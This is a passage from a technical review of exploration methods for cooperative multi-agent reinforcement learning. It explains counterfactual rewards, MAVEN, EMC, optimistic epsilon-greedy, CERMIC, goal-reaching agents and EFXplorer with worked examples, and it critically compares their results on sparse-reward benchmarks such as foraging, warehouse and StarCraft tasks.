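The experiments used another task with a door and two switches, set in two rooms on a 10 × 10 grid. Each agent saw its own position and whether the door was open. Episodes lasted 50 steps and gave no task reward. Agents trained to maximize either joint entropy or their separate entropies reached high joint entropy but poor mixture entropy. Agents trained to maximize mixture entropy raised both and covered different parts of the grid.

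Zamboni and colleagues then used these policies as starting points for a task with a reward in the far corner of the closed room. With episodes of 50 steps, agents that started from the mixture policies learned faster and performed better than agents that started with random behaviour. Agents that started from separate-entropy policies did worse than those that started with random behaviour. Their policies had become almost deterministic within the area an agent can reach alone, so they rarely tried anything that would open the door. With 150 steps, the mixture still sped up learning, but joint entropy did not help substantially. Each result comes from only four runs, but the joint objective's failure is what we would expect when episodes are short.

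### Rewarding one agent's contribution

A reward for joint novelty goes to the whole team, so an agent that stands still receives as much as the one that made the discovery. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (February 2026) gives each agent its own reward. The method compares what happened with what would have happened if that agent had kept its previous observation while its teammates moved as they did.

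A fixed random network compresses each agent's observation into four numbers, and the program joins these into one vector for the team. It measures how far the actual vector and the stand-still vector each lie from their k-th nearest neighbours among the team's earlier vectors, and takes the larger distance as a radius. Then it counts how many of the agent's own past observations lie within that radius of its current observation (n₁) and of its previous one (n₀). The reward is

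min[ ln(1 + e^(ψ(n₀ + 1) − ψ(n₁ + 1))), 5 ]

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm. If the agent moves from an observation with 20 neighbours to one with 3, it earns 1.92. The reverse move earns 0.16. The paper's explanation describes a reward for observations that fit the team's behaviour, but its algorithm reverses the sign before paying out, so agents in fact earn more for rarer observations. Teammates affect the reward only through the radius.

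The main test uses simulated rovers that earn a reward at the end of an episode if enough of them observe a point of interest at the same time. With two points, teams of 6, 8 and 10 rovers needed 3, 4 and 5 rovers observing the same point at once, respectively. Agents rewarded for the variety of their own observations did moderately well, but those with counterfactual rewards did better at every team size. With one point, teams of 3 to 6 rovers needed every rover to observe it at once. Agents rewarded for the variety of their own observations failed, while those with counterfactual rewards still earned high team rewards.

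In the rover tests, the program multiplies the counterfactual reward by a point's value when a rover gets close to it, which gives the rovers a hint. The counterfactual reward also did better in three particle games without this hint. None of the tests compares it with a plain reward for joint novelty, so they show that some information about the team helps, but not that the counterfactual is the best way to use it. The estimates also become less accurate as the team grows.

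Mixing the two rewards sped up early learning when there were two points of interest. The best weight for the reward for an agent's own variety was 0.5 where that reward worked moderately well alone, and 0.1 where it failed alone. This makes sense because separate exploration is more useful when agents can find more on their own.

### Changing what teammates see

*MIR* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. Each agent receives its own novelty reward plus the highest novelty in any teammate's observation, because an agent can change what its teammates see, for example by unlocking a door. Agents whose own novelty is high get more of this extra reward, so that agents don't stop exploring for themselves.

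They added this to two methods designed for single agents. NovelD rewards a rise in novelty from one step to the next, and DEIR rewards observations unlike earlier ones in the episode. The tests used mazes with doors, keys and switches, where the team earns up to 2 points if all agents reach the goal and nothing otherwise. The table shows the best average reward on some of the maps with switches.

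| Agents and map size | NovelD | NovelD with MIR | DEIR | DEIR with MIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents, 8 × 8 | 1.42 | 1.33 | 0.40 | 1.54 |
| 2 agents, 12 × 12 | 0.94 | 1.26 | 0.13 | 1.44 |
| 2 agents, 16 × 16 | 0.44 | 1.25 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 3 agents, 8 × 8 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 3 agents, 12 × 12 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

MIR raised DEIR's score on 14 of the 15 maps and NovelD's on 10. It lowered NovelD's score on four maps, all 8 × 8 or 10 × 10, where NovelD already did fairly well. On the larger maps with three agents, every method scored close to zero, including those with MIR. The scores are the best that each method reached and have no error ranges, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

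MIR's reward does not depend on whether the agent caused its teammate's discovery. MACE did worse when its reward left out this causal link, which suggests MIR could improve by including it. Chen and colleagues warn that MIR may hurt performance on hard tasks that need no collaboration, and that it can hardly reward actions whose effect on teammates comes much later.

### Sharing novelty within an episode

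Never Give Up (NGU) rewards a learner for reaching states unlike those it has seen earlier in the episode. *Extending NGU to Multi-Agent RL* (Hernandez, Fernández and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified team version in a game of tag, where several pursuers chase one evader and all earn a reward when any of them catches it. In one variant, once k different agents had visited a state, it no longer counted as novel for any agent.

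With k = 1, sharing novelty in this way worked about as well as keeping it separate. Sharing led to faster learning at first, but the separate version overtook it. Results were clearly worse with k = 2 or 3, possibly because these settings break Iqbal and Sha's second condition. A state that only one agent has visited stays novel, so that agent can keep collecting a reward for returning to it.

The best results came when each pursuer judged novelty separately but all of them learned from a shared store of experience. Sharing experience may therefore help agents more than sharing a measure of novelty. But this was one task, with 15 runs of 200,000 steps. A single pursuer can earn the reward for the whole team, so the results are weak evidence about tasks that need several agents at once.

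### Which reward suits which task

Counting combinations of agents' positions is unnecessary if the team could still succeed with its members visiting the same places at different times. In tasks like collecting scattered treasures, agents should know where their teammates have been and avoid those places, which favours burrowing or the mixture objective. If all the agents must reach one place but need not arrive together, sharing novelty is harmful, and independent or leader-follower rewards are better.

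If success depends on where several agents are at the same moment, as with the heavy box or a point that needs six rovers, the novelty reward should include the joint state. This is easier with a small team than a large one. Tasks with doors and switches are an intermediate case, because one agent's position determines where another can go. Rewarding agents for their teammates' discoveries works well in these tasks and doesn't require a record of every combination of agents' states.

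When a task contains more than one of these demands, as many do, the strength of each agent's bonus matters as well as its type. *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that researchers have paid far more attention to what counts as novel than to how much each agent should explore. Its method adjusts the bonus according to the team's progress and how reliable each agent's novelty signal is. Giving agents different fixed weights is not enough. Hernandez and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 for different pursuers and found no improvement over using 0.1 for all of them.

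*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) returns to judging novelty separately for each agent because this avoids the huge joint state space. Its method, EFXplorer, also limits the harm this can cause, since an agent seeking novelty may disrupt a routine its teammates depend on. EFXplorer gives each agent a novelty target and compares two quantities at every step: how much better the joint action is for the task than the team's usual behaviour, and how far the agent's novelty exceeds its target. The agent learns from the smaller of the two, so no amount of novelty can make up for an action that harms the task badly enough.

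EFXplorer outperformed strong baselines on three benchmark suites. However, it raises its novelty targets only when episodes earn more task reward than a running reference level, so the targets stay where they started if the team has never earned any reward. The method therefore looks better suited to improving a team that already has some success than to finding a first, very rare reward.

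## How do teams explore together without counts?

Counts, pseudo-counts and random networks all measure how new a situation is. Several other methods instead encourage agents, for example, to follow one joint plan for a whole episode, change what a teammate can do, or repeat an action that once earned a high reward. Some of these methods derive their signal from the task's reward, so the signal is weak or absent until the team has earned some reward.

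### Shared plans, surprise and influence

Agents that explore independently rarely keep to the same plan for long. *MAVEN* (Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with a random variable z that all agents share. It draws one value of z at the start of each episode, and every agent's action values depend on that value until the episode ends. In the heavy box room, one value might come to make both agents push north, and another might make both push east.

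Left alone, all values of z could end up producing the same behaviour. MAVEN therefore trains a classifier q to guess z from the team's trajectory, meaning its states and actions, and adds a reward of

ln q(z | trajectory) − ln p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing that value. With four equally likely values, the reward is 1.28 if the classifier gives the right one a probability of 0.9, and zero if it can only guess.

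This reward doesn't depend on the task, so the agents can learn several distinct joint behaviours before their first success. But nothing steers those behaviours towards the goal. A separate policy learns which values of z earn the most, but it can't learn this until one of them succeeds. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2021) object in *Episodic Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Curiosity-driven Exploration* that using z still means searching the space of joint behaviours, which is inefficient in large state spaces. Amato calls MAVEN very influential but complex, and notes that newer methods can outperform it.

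Mahajan and colleagues also wanted to address a weakness of QMIX that more exploration does not fix. In their three-by-three example, the action pair (1,1) earns 10.4, (1,2) and (2,1) earn nothing, and the other six pairs earn 10. After training on all nine pairs equally often, QMIX valued (1,1) at 6.1 and (3,3) at 11.9, so its agents would choose a pair that earns 10. By the paper's theorem, they would do so even if (1,1) earned 15. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed training time, raising epsilon makes QMIX less likely to learn the best action. In a ten-step game that starts with a similar choice, QMIX got stuck at a return of 10, while MAVEN reached the maximum of 13.

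EMC, the method of Zheng and colleagues, rewards errors in predicting the agents' values. It learns individual values Qᵢ from the task's reward alone, adding them up as VDN does, and trains a second set of networks Q̃ᵢ to predict them. The team's intrinsic reward is the average error over n agents:

r = (1/n) Σ ‖ Q̃ᵢ(τᵢ) − Qᵢ(τᵢ) ‖

If an agent's values for its three actions are 0.3, 0 and 0.4 and the predicted values are all zero, the prediction error is 0.5. Because the values come from a shared reward, they shift when teammates change their behaviour, so the errors can draw agents to situations where they depend on each other. EMC also stores the best return that the team has obtained from each state and pulls the learned values towards it, which helps the team repeat a rare success.

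EMC is weakest at the start of training. While every reward is zero, the correct values are zero everywhere, and the networks soon predict them with little error. *Strangeness-driven Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise warns that useful exploration may start late, because the values first need a lot of training on the task's reward.

*Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, the source of the heavy box task, rewards agents for affecting each other. Its simpler method, EITI, measures how much one agent's state and action change the probabilities of another's next state. Suppose agent 2 steps towards a door and gets through 10% of the time on average, but always gets through when agent 1 stands on a switch. The influence is then ln(1 / 0.1), or 2.3. The second method, EDTI, also accounts for whether the influence is useful. In the door example, it multiplies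 1 − 0.1/1 = 0.9 by the value to agent 2 of being on the other side, then adds any effect on agent 2's immediate reward.

That value includes intrinsic rewards, so an unexplored room behind the door has value even before the team has earned any task reward. If the room turns out to be useless, EDTI's reward for opening the door fades as the room becomes less novel. EITI doesn't filter out useless interactions in this way. Both methods have to estimate the influence between agents, and *Self-Motivated Multi-Agent Exploration* (2023) argues that with large teams this requires an approximation, which can make the methods fail.

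### An estimate that only moves up

Optimistic epsilon-greedy exploration deals with good actions that look bad because of teammates' mistakes. Zhang and colleagues, whose three-by-three game showed how QMIX undervalues a risky action, give each agent a second estimate f for every action. It changes only when a result beats it:

f ← f + α (r − f) if r > f; otherwise f stays the same

In that game, the reward is 8 if both agents choose action 1, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. The table shows six tries of action 1 by agent 1, with α = 0.5 and f starting at −12.

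| Partner's action | Reward | Average so far | Optimistic estimate f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −12 | −12 | −12 |
| 1 | 8 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | −12 | −5.3 | −2 |
| 1 | 8 | −2 | 3 |
| 2 | −12 | −4 | 3 |
| 3 | −12 | −5.3 | 3 |

The average ends at −5.3, worse than the −4 that actions 2 and 3 earn against a random partner. The optimistic estimate has reached 3 and will approach 8 with more successes. The optimistic estimate for actions 2 and 3 can never rise above 0, because they never earn more than that.

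The team sees only a shared reward, so the full method applies the rule to the sum of the agents' estimates. A plain sum is enough because f never has to fit the bad outcomes. For example, if both agents rate action 1 at 4 and the others at 0, the sum is correct for (1,1) and (2,2). For (1,2), the sum is 4 instead of −12, but the rule ignores overestimates.

An agent draws an action with probability proportional to e^f, where f is the action's estimate rescaled to lie between 0 and β, in the cases where ordinary epsilon-greedy would choose uniformly at random. β starts at zero, which makes the draw uniform, and rises as the estimates improve. With β = 2 and three actions, an agent draws the best action 79% of the time if the other two have rescaled estimates of 0. Eight agents drawing this way find the best joint action 15% of the time, compared with once in 6,561 tries for uniform choice.

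These odds apply only once the estimates are right, which requires a first success. In the game that rewards only (1,2), all estimates are equal until the team finds that pair, so the agents choose uniformly and may repeat failed pairs. Joint counts would prevent that repetition. After the first reward, the optimistic agents return to (1,2) often, whereas agents that follow counts alone move on to whatever they have tried least.

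Zhang and colleagues prove that f converges to the highest achievable return. The expected gap between the two shrinks at least as fast as (1 − cα)^t over t tries of an action, where c is the probability that all teammates choose their matching actions. For eight agents that choose among three actions at random, c is 1/2,187. With α = 0.5, the bound takes about 3,000 tries to halve.

Because noisy rewards can mislead best-case estimates, the practical version gives disappointing results a small weight instead of ignoring them. The weight is 0.01 in the simpler tasks and 0.5 in StarCraft. In the game above, this choice would strongly affect an agent's estimate for action 1 when it plays with a random partner. The estimate would settle at about 7.6 with a weight of 0.01, but at −2 with a weight of 0.5, barely above the −2.4 for the other actions.

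The clearest test is a hunting game in which two predators earn 10 points for attacking at the same time and lose 2 or 4 if one attacks alone. QMIX learned to do nothing. With the 4-point penalty, adding noise to its values or a curiosity reward for badly predicted returns didn't change that. With optimistic exploration, both QMIX and VDN learned to hunt at either penalty. On six StarCraft battles, QMIX with optimistic exploration won at least as often as the best competing methods. But teams in those battles earn a reward for every hit on an enemy, so the results don't test the search for a first reward.

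### Curiosity that takes teammates into account

Teammates' constant movement can distract a curious agent. *Wonder Wins Ways* (Pan, Liu and Wang, 2025) adjusts each agent's curiosity according to what that agent infers about its teammates' intentions.

Their method, CERMIC, compresses an agent's state s and action a into a short random summary x. Training keeps information in x that helps predict the agent's next state and discards the rest, so that unpredictable noise has less effect. The intrinsic reward is

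r = √ KL( p(x | s, a) ‖ N(0, I) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. N(0, I) is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in every component. If x is a single number with variance 1, the reward is 1.41 when its mean is 2 and 0 when its mean is 0.

Each agent also builds a graph of the teammates it has seen, with their predicted states and relative positions. A feature computed from the graph shifts the divergence estimate, and training keeps the shifted estimate within fixed limits. The size of the shift depends on how well the inferred intentions fit the earlier ones and the last reward. Early in training the inferences are poor, so they have little influence.

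Pan and colleagues use a theorem to connect this reward to count-style bonuses. When transitions and rewards are linear in known features, an idealised version of the reward stays within a factor of √2 of a UCB bonus and shrinks as the agent learns. The theorem doesn't cover the reward the program computes, which is an approximation.

CERMIC can explore before any success because its curiosity doesn't depend on task reward. But while the reward stays at zero, the agents can't use it to judge whether they have understood their teammates. CERMIC also learns slowly at first, which Pan and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of learning intentions from partial views. Starting with a pretrained model of intentions made learning much faster.

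The experiments tested CERMIC as an addition to QMIX and to MAPPO, a standard method that trains the agents' policies directly. On 15 tasks, mostly with sparse rewards, the better of the two versions scored highest on 11 and tied for first on one. Some leads were tiny, such as 1.57 against 1.56. The results for different team sizes are more informative. In a task where agents balance a load together, MAPPO with a curiosity method designed for single agents had an average contribution per agent of 12.3 with two agents and 12.1 with eight. With CERMIC instead, the average rose from 14.4 with two agents to 17.3 with eight.

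### Aiming at a goal without seeking novelty

Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, use no novelty bonus. The user describes success as a goal, such as reducing the enemies' total health to zero in a StarCraft battle. The agents learn how their actions relate to the outcomes the team reached later in the same episode, even in episodes it lost.

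Two networks turn an agent's observation and action (o, a) and a goal g into points in the same space, and the score of an action is the negative distance between them:

f(o, a, g) = −‖ φ(o, a) − ψ(g) ‖

Training moves (o, a) closer to an outcome that the team reached later in that episode and away from randomly chosen outcomes. In the ideal case, e^f becomes proportional to the discounted probability of reaching g. Each agent learns to choose actions that score highly for the user's goal. A battle that ends with the enemies at 60% of their health is an example of how to reach 60%. If the networks generalise well, it also helps the agents judge which actions lead towards zero.

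The tests used a fast imitation of the StarCraft benchmark in which the only reward is 1 for a win. The table shows each method's highest average win rate, with standard deviations over five runs.

| Battle | Goal reaching | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 marines against 3 | 0.94 ± 0.06 | 0.36 ± 0.49 |
| 8 marines against 8 | 0.84 ± 0.07 | 0 |
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots against the same | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0 |
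| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0 |
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 0.95 ± 0.03 | 0 |

In the battle with two types of unit on each side, the agents first fled to the edge of the map and died there. Later they learned to stand still and shoot, and then to retreat between shots and concentrate their fire. Nimonkar and colleagues report that the agents tried several distinct strategies before their first win. MAPPO never won this battle, even with extra noise in its actions or network weights, or with a reward for more random behaviour. MASER, which is designed for sparse rewards, won 1% of the time.

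The goal-reaching agents had an advantage because, although all methods received the same reward, only these agents started with a description of a win. The others had to win to learn what a win was. The choice of enemy health as the goal explains less of their success than it might seem to, since the agents did even better when the goal was a full observation with arbitrary values for everything except the enemies' health. None of the competing methods was count-based, so the results don't show how well counting would work under these conditions.

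Goal reaching also had a smaller lead when battles began with random units and positions. MAPPO ended with a higher average win rate for teams of five, but goal reaching did better for teams of ten. Nimonkar and colleagues suspect that the randomness makes ordinary agents explore more widely.

The method needs episodes that end in different outcomes. If the goal in the heavy box room is only the position of the box, and the agents never move it, every episode has the same outcome and the networks have nothing to compare. The agents must therefore first push the box together by chance in some episodes.

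### Can a bonus harm the team?

Son and colleagues argue that adding a bonus to the task's reward can distort what the team learns. Most methods maximise the sum

task return + β × intrinsic return

Suppose a team can either deliver a load for a reward of 1 or explore for five steps and receive a novelty bonus of 0.3, multiplied by a weight β, at each step. With β = 1, exploring yields 1.5 in total, so the team prefers it to delivering the load. With β = 0.1, exploring yields 0.15 and the team prefers delivery. A bonus that fades with repeated visits should distort the values only temporarily, but the distortion may persist in a large environment if the team keeps finding something new throughout training.

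Teammates make exploration harder. If one agent leaves a shared task to explore, everyone's reward falls, and its partners may learn to avoid their own actions even though those actions were right.

Son and colleagues' remedy, EFXplorer, keeps the two rewards separate. Each agent learns from the smaller of two values, the joint action's advantage for the task (A) and the agent's surplus of novelty over its target (S). If A = −0.5 and S = 3, adding them with a weight of β = 0.2 on S would give +0.1 and encourage the action, while EFXplorer uses −0.5 and discourages it.

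The protection can fail when the agent is far below its novelty target, because S can then be lower than A. For example, if A = −0.5 and S = −2, the agent learns from novelty even though the action hurts the task.

The targets therefore control how much the team explores. After each batch, the program finds the episodes that beat the reference level for task reward and picks the most novel one. It then moves the targets part of the way towards that episode's novelty. For example, with a rate of 0.3, a target of 1 moves to 1.6 if the episode's novelty is 3. When the experimenters kept the targets at their starting values, exploration stopped, which suggests that the method does little for a team that has not yet earned a reward.

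EFXplorer measures novelty by how hard it is to get from one state to another:

d(x, y) = ln [ p(y | start at y) / p(y | start at x) ]

Here p is the discounted probability of being in y later. If it is 0.20 starting from y and 0.02 starting from x, the distance from x to y is ln 10, or 2.3. Two places a metre apart can therefore be far apart by this measure if a wall separates them. An agent's bonus is the smallest distance from any state it visited earlier in the episode to its current state. Each agent uses its own states to learn the distance. Versions that used joint states or observations did worse, as did versions that replaced the distance with pseudo-counts or random network distillation.

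In a simulated battle of five marines against six, EFXplorer won 60% of the time after 20 million steps. Its return was 0.80, on a scale where a random team scores 0 and a reference performance scores 1. Simply adding the bonus to MAPPO's reward gave a return of about 0.30, whether β was 0.1 or 1. When eight agents had to pass through a narrow corridor, adding the bonus worked well with β = 0.1 but not with 0.02 or 1.

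Other results suggest the harm from added bonuses depends on the task. In a game of tag and a task where agents turn a wheel, adding the bonus reached averages of 0.99 and 1.00, respectively, over five values of β from 0.01 to 1. EFXplorer reached 1.00 on both and learned only slightly faster. Most of the test tasks also reward progress along the way, so they show how well EFXplorer protects a team that is already learning rather than how well it finds a rare reward.

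### Bonuses that only affect the choice of action

The objection applies less to a bonus that agents use only to choose actions, as in COE's foraging version. The training target then contains no bonus, so the values still estimate the task's reward. Optimistic epsilon-greedy has the same advantage.

This works because Q-learning can learn the value of one policy from episodes collected with another. MAPPO, which Son and colleagues built EFXplorer on, instead improves the policy that collected the data, so a bonus used in choosing actions would also affect what it learns.

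Some distortion remains even with Q-learning, because exploration determines which joint actions are in the data and QMIX fits the common ones most closely. Mahajan and colleagues' example shows that trying all pairs of actions equally often can lead QMIX to the wrong choice. An exploring agent can also spoil its teammates' attempts during training, and COE's separate values do not prevent this.

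### Information and cost

The table compares what each method's exploration signal requires during training and how its computational demands grow with the number of agents n. It includes COE for comparison.

| Method | Information it needs | Growth with the number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| COE | Global state and earlier agents' actions | Up to k^n counts per state, or one per joint action tried |
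| MAVEN | The team's whole trajectory | One set of values per agent, but many more joint behaviours for z to cover |
| EMC | Each agent's history, the team reward and past states | One value prediction per agent |
| EITI and EDTI | Other agents' states and actions | Up to n(n − 1) influences, or 56 for eight agents |
| Optimistic epsilon-greedy | Global state, observations and team reward | One extra estimate per action for each agent |
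| CERMIC | Each agent's own observations and the team reward | Each agent models up to n − 1 teammates |
| Goal reaching | A goal, and all observations to record what the team reached | One network that all agents share |
| EFXplorer | Each agent's own state and the team reward | One distance network and one novelty target per agent |

Methods with low growth can still be demanding to train or run. EFXplorer took about 1.7 times as long to train as MAPPO and used roughly twice the graphics memory. After training, MAVEN's agents must all receive the same value of z before each episode.

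## Which methods do best on sparse-reward cooperative tasks?

Most results so far come from researchers who tested their own method on tasks they chose. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* is a broader comparison of eleven methods, none of them developed by the researchers who ran it. In it, standard algorithms without an exploration bonus mostly beat the methods designed for exploration. None of the eleven uses visit counts, so the evidence for count-based exploration comes from smaller studies.

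### What a fair comparison needs

The number of training steps can determine which method looks best. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*. On the foraging task 15x15-4p-3f, QMIX reached a return of 0.15 with two million training steps. In the COE experiments, it reached 0.51 with four million.

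The same benchmark includes MAA2C, in which each agent learns a probability for every action and a shared network uses the global state to estimate how well the team is doing. MAA2C can't reuse old experience, so Papoudakis and colleagues gave it ten times as many steps as QMIX. After 20 million steps it scored 1.00 on this task, compared with 0.93 for COE after four million. On the two other large grids, MAA2C scored 0.87 and 0.95, while COE scored 0.45 and 0.69. COE may well learn in fewer steps, but researchers with a fast simulator might not need it.

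Methods trained for the same number of steps can also take very different amounts of time. In the 2025 benchmark, EMC took an average of 19 days to train on a warehouse task, while MAA2C took nine hours.

A learner with a bonus should also be compared with the same learner without it, because a good result may come from the learner rather than the bonus. More tuning may also explain a good result, and COE's designers tuned their own method far more than they tuned QMIX.

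Runs on sparse-reward tasks often either succeed completely or fail completely, so comparisons based on a few runs are unreliable. If two methods each have a 50% chance of success per run and each is run five times, there is a 34% chance that one gets at least two more successes than the other, a gap of 0.4 or more in success rate.

Finally, a task tests exploration only if random play rarely finds the reward. The StarCraft battle 3s_vs_5z, with its usual frequent rewards, fails this condition. Plain Q-learning, with each agent learning on its own, did best of the nine algorithms compared on it in 2020.

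### What the common tests demand

In the harder foraging tasks, agents must find food and then act simultaneously to collect it. In 2s-9x9-3p-2f, three agents look for two food items on a 9 × 9 grid, and each agent sees only two cells in every direction. In this cooperative version, all three must load an item in the same time step. Even when all three are standing beside it, agents that choose among their six actions at random succeed on average once in 216 tries. The foraging tasks in COE's experiments were easier because agents could see the whole grid and collect some items alone.

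The multi-robot warehouse task is hard because a robot must find a requested shelf, load it and carry it to a workstation before it gets any reward. It then has to return the shelf to an empty place. The robot sees only the 3 × 3 cells around it, and it can turn left, turn right, move forward, or load/unload a shelf. If a delivery took 12 particular actions in a row, a robot choosing among these four actions at random would complete it about once in 17 million attempts. The real odds are better because many routes work. One robot can make a delivery alone, but robots can block each other in the narrow aisles.

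In rooms with doors and switches, one agent has to stay on a switch, for which it gets no reward, while another goes through the door. An agent that picks at random among five actions, one of which is to wait, waits ten steps in a row about once in 10 million attempts.

In StarCraft, "sparse" can mean several things. Han, Dastani and Wang (2025), in *Credit Assignment and Focused Exploration for Sparse-reward Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two versions. In the "sparse" version, the team still earns 10 points for each enemy killed and loses 5 for each of its own units killed. In the "super sparse" version, its only rewards are 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. They report that MASER and FoX, which had done well with partly sparse rewards, struggled to learn in the super sparse version.

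### The 2025 benchmark

The experimenters gave every algorithm the same number of steps on each task: 10 million for foraging, 20 million for Pressure Plate (a chain of locked rooms), 40 million for the warehouse, and 40 or 100 million for the cooking game Overcooked. They reported the result of the best policy from each run, averaged over five seeds. They did little tuning and used either default settings or the ones each method's designers recommend for hard tasks.

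Seven of the algorithms have no special exploration method:

- QMIX and QPLEX, a more flexible form of value decomposition
- MAA2C and MAPPO
- HAPPO, which here gives each agent its own network
- MAT-DEC, which uses a transformer
- COMA, which judges an agent's action against the alternatives it had

EMC, MASER, EOI and CDS each add an intrinsic reward to an existing learner. EMC rewards agents for reaching situations whose values it predicts badly, and MASER rewards them for reaching subgoals picked from past experience. EOI and CDS encourage agents to behave differently from one another, and CDS also has them share useful experience.

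The table shows scores on five of the sparse tasks. A foraging score of 1 means the team collected all the food. The warehouse and Overcooked scores have no such ceiling.

| Algorithm | Foraging, 9 × 9, 3 agents | Foraging, 20 × 20, 5 agents | Tiny warehouse, 4 agents | Small warehouse, 4 agents | Overcooked, Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0 |
| MASER (on QMIX) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0 |
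| QPLEX | 0.60 ± 0.49 | 0.00 | 11.7 ± 10.8 | 0.94 ± 0.63 | 87 ± 123 |
| EMC (on QPLEX) | 0.50 ± 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0 |
| CDS (on QPLEX) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 27.4 ± 6.9 | 4.11 ± 0.32 | 187 ± 133 |
| MAA2C | 0.59 ± 0.38 | 0.78 ± 0.02 | 6.9 ± 7.1 | 1.38 ± 1.26 | 287 ± 9 |
| EOI (on MAA2C) | 0.00 | 0.03 | 12.1 ± 4.6 | 0.17 ± 0.01 | 280 ± 0 |
| MAPPO | 0.18 ± 0.35 | 0.57 ± 0.18 | 17.1 ± 5.3 | 4.14 ± 2.12 | 280 ± 0 |
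| HAPPO | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.1 ± 0.7 | 9.69 ± 3.19 | 0 |
| MAT-DEC | 0.34 ± 0.24 | 0.29 ± 0.09 | 27.9 ± 19.7 | 0.00 | 0 |
| COMA | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.2 |

The experimenters name QPLEX, MAPPO, MAA2C and CDS as the most consistent algorithms, but that judgement also covers tasks with frequent rewards, such as spreading out over landmarks, and three games that agents play from screen images. On the sparse tasks alone, CDS was far from consistent, scoring zero on six of the seven foraging tasks but ranking among the best in the warehouse. QPLEX scored almost nothing on the four hardest foraging tasks. MAPPO was never at the bottom in these five columns, and MAA2C was clearly best at foraging on large grids.

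The results are more mixed when each exploration method is compared with the algorithm it builds on. CDS raised QPLEX's score on all three warehouse tasks but lowered it in foraging. EOI improved on MAA2C in two of the warehouse tasks but did much worse in foraging. EMC scored below QPLEX in four of the five columns above. MASER scored best of all eleven algorithms on Pressure Plate with four agents, but did much worse than MAPPO with six.

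On some tasks, every algorithm failed. In Coordination Ring, an Overcooked kitchen, no score exceeded 0.13. On 4s-11x11-3p-2f, a foraging task with three agents, QMIX averaged 0.08 and the others scored zero.

Some of the results may come from fewer than five runs, so the error ranges deserve some caution. MAT-DEC's result on the smallest warehouse task, 6.00 ± 8.49, matches the mean and standard deviation of three runs that score 18, 0 and 0. QPLEX's 87 ± 123 in Overcooked also matches three runs, two of which score 0.

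### Does the explanation apply to counts?

The researchers say EMC and MASER failed because both methods rely on learned values. If the agents almost never see a reward, these values contain little information about the task, so intrinsic rewards or subgoals based on them mislead the agents.

This can't be the whole explanation. On 2s-12x12-2p-2f, the least sparse of the foraging tasks, QMIX alone scored 0.89, so rewards were not hard to find. MASER, which adds subgoals to QMIX, scored 0.01. The subgoals must have hurt performance for some other reason, perhaps because MASER's recommended settings come from StarCraft. The experimenters suggest that EOI failed in foraging because encouraging individuality interferes with close cooperation.

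A bonus of 1/√N, where N is the visitation count, depends only on where the team has been, so it is as accurate before the first reward as after it. If all learned values are zero, COE's action rule follows the counts.

But a bonus can only help the team find the reward. The base learner then has to learn from a few successes. COE's base learner is QMIX, which scored 0.08 or less on five of the seven foraging tasks. On the 20 × 20 grid, MAA2C reached 0.78 without a bonus, so random variation in the agents' actions was enough to find food there. QMIX may have failed on that task as much because of how it learns, or how quickly its epsilon falls, as because it doesn't seek novelty. Adding a count-based bonus to MAA2C would test this more directly than adding one to QMIX.

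### Count bonuses beside newer methods

SMPE², a method by Kontogiannis and colleagues, builds on MAA2C. Each agent learns to predict, from its own observation, the useful parts of what its teammates observe. SMPE² uses SimHash to compress the agent's internal summary z, its "belief", into a code. It then gives the agent a bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of times that code has appeared, so rarer codes earn larger bonuses. Because the codes would shift as the network that produces z learns, SMPE² updates that network only at intervals.

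The belief depends only on the agent's current observation, so it can't contain information that the observation lacks. But it lets two observations that imply the same thing about the teammates share a count, even if they differ in irrelevant details.

The experiments used the same step budgets as the 2025 benchmark, with six seeds. SMPE² fully solved 2s-9x9-3p-2f and 4s-11x11-3p-2f. Ten of the eleven benchmarked algorithms had earned no reward on the second task. Without the count bonus, SMPE² failed completely. It also did worse when it counted plain observations instead of beliefs, and when it lacked the filters that discard irrelevant features.

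In the warehouse, SMPE² beat MAPPO, MAA2C, EOI, EMC and MASER. This is the strongest evidence for a count bonus on a hard cooperative task, but it comes from the method's designers, two of whom also worked on the benchmark. The comparison left out HAPPO, MAT-DEC and CDS, which had the three highest scores on the benchmark's four-agent tiny warehouse task. It also left out COE.

Han and colleagues' method, ISA, also uses counts, but only for the parts of the global state that an agent can affect. It first lets the agents act at random and measures how much information each agent's actions give about the change in each component of the state, given what its teammates did. Components that score above a threshold make up that agent's "influence scope". In a battle of three marines against three, an agent's scope contains its own position and the enemies' health. All three agents can affect the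 enemies' health, so ISA keeps one count for that shared part and a separate count for each agent's own part. An agent that moves gets a bonus only for its own part, while one that shoots can also earn the shared bonus.

ISA uses counts only until the team wins its first battle. It then stops exploring, saves the winning state, and trains the agents to reach that state again.

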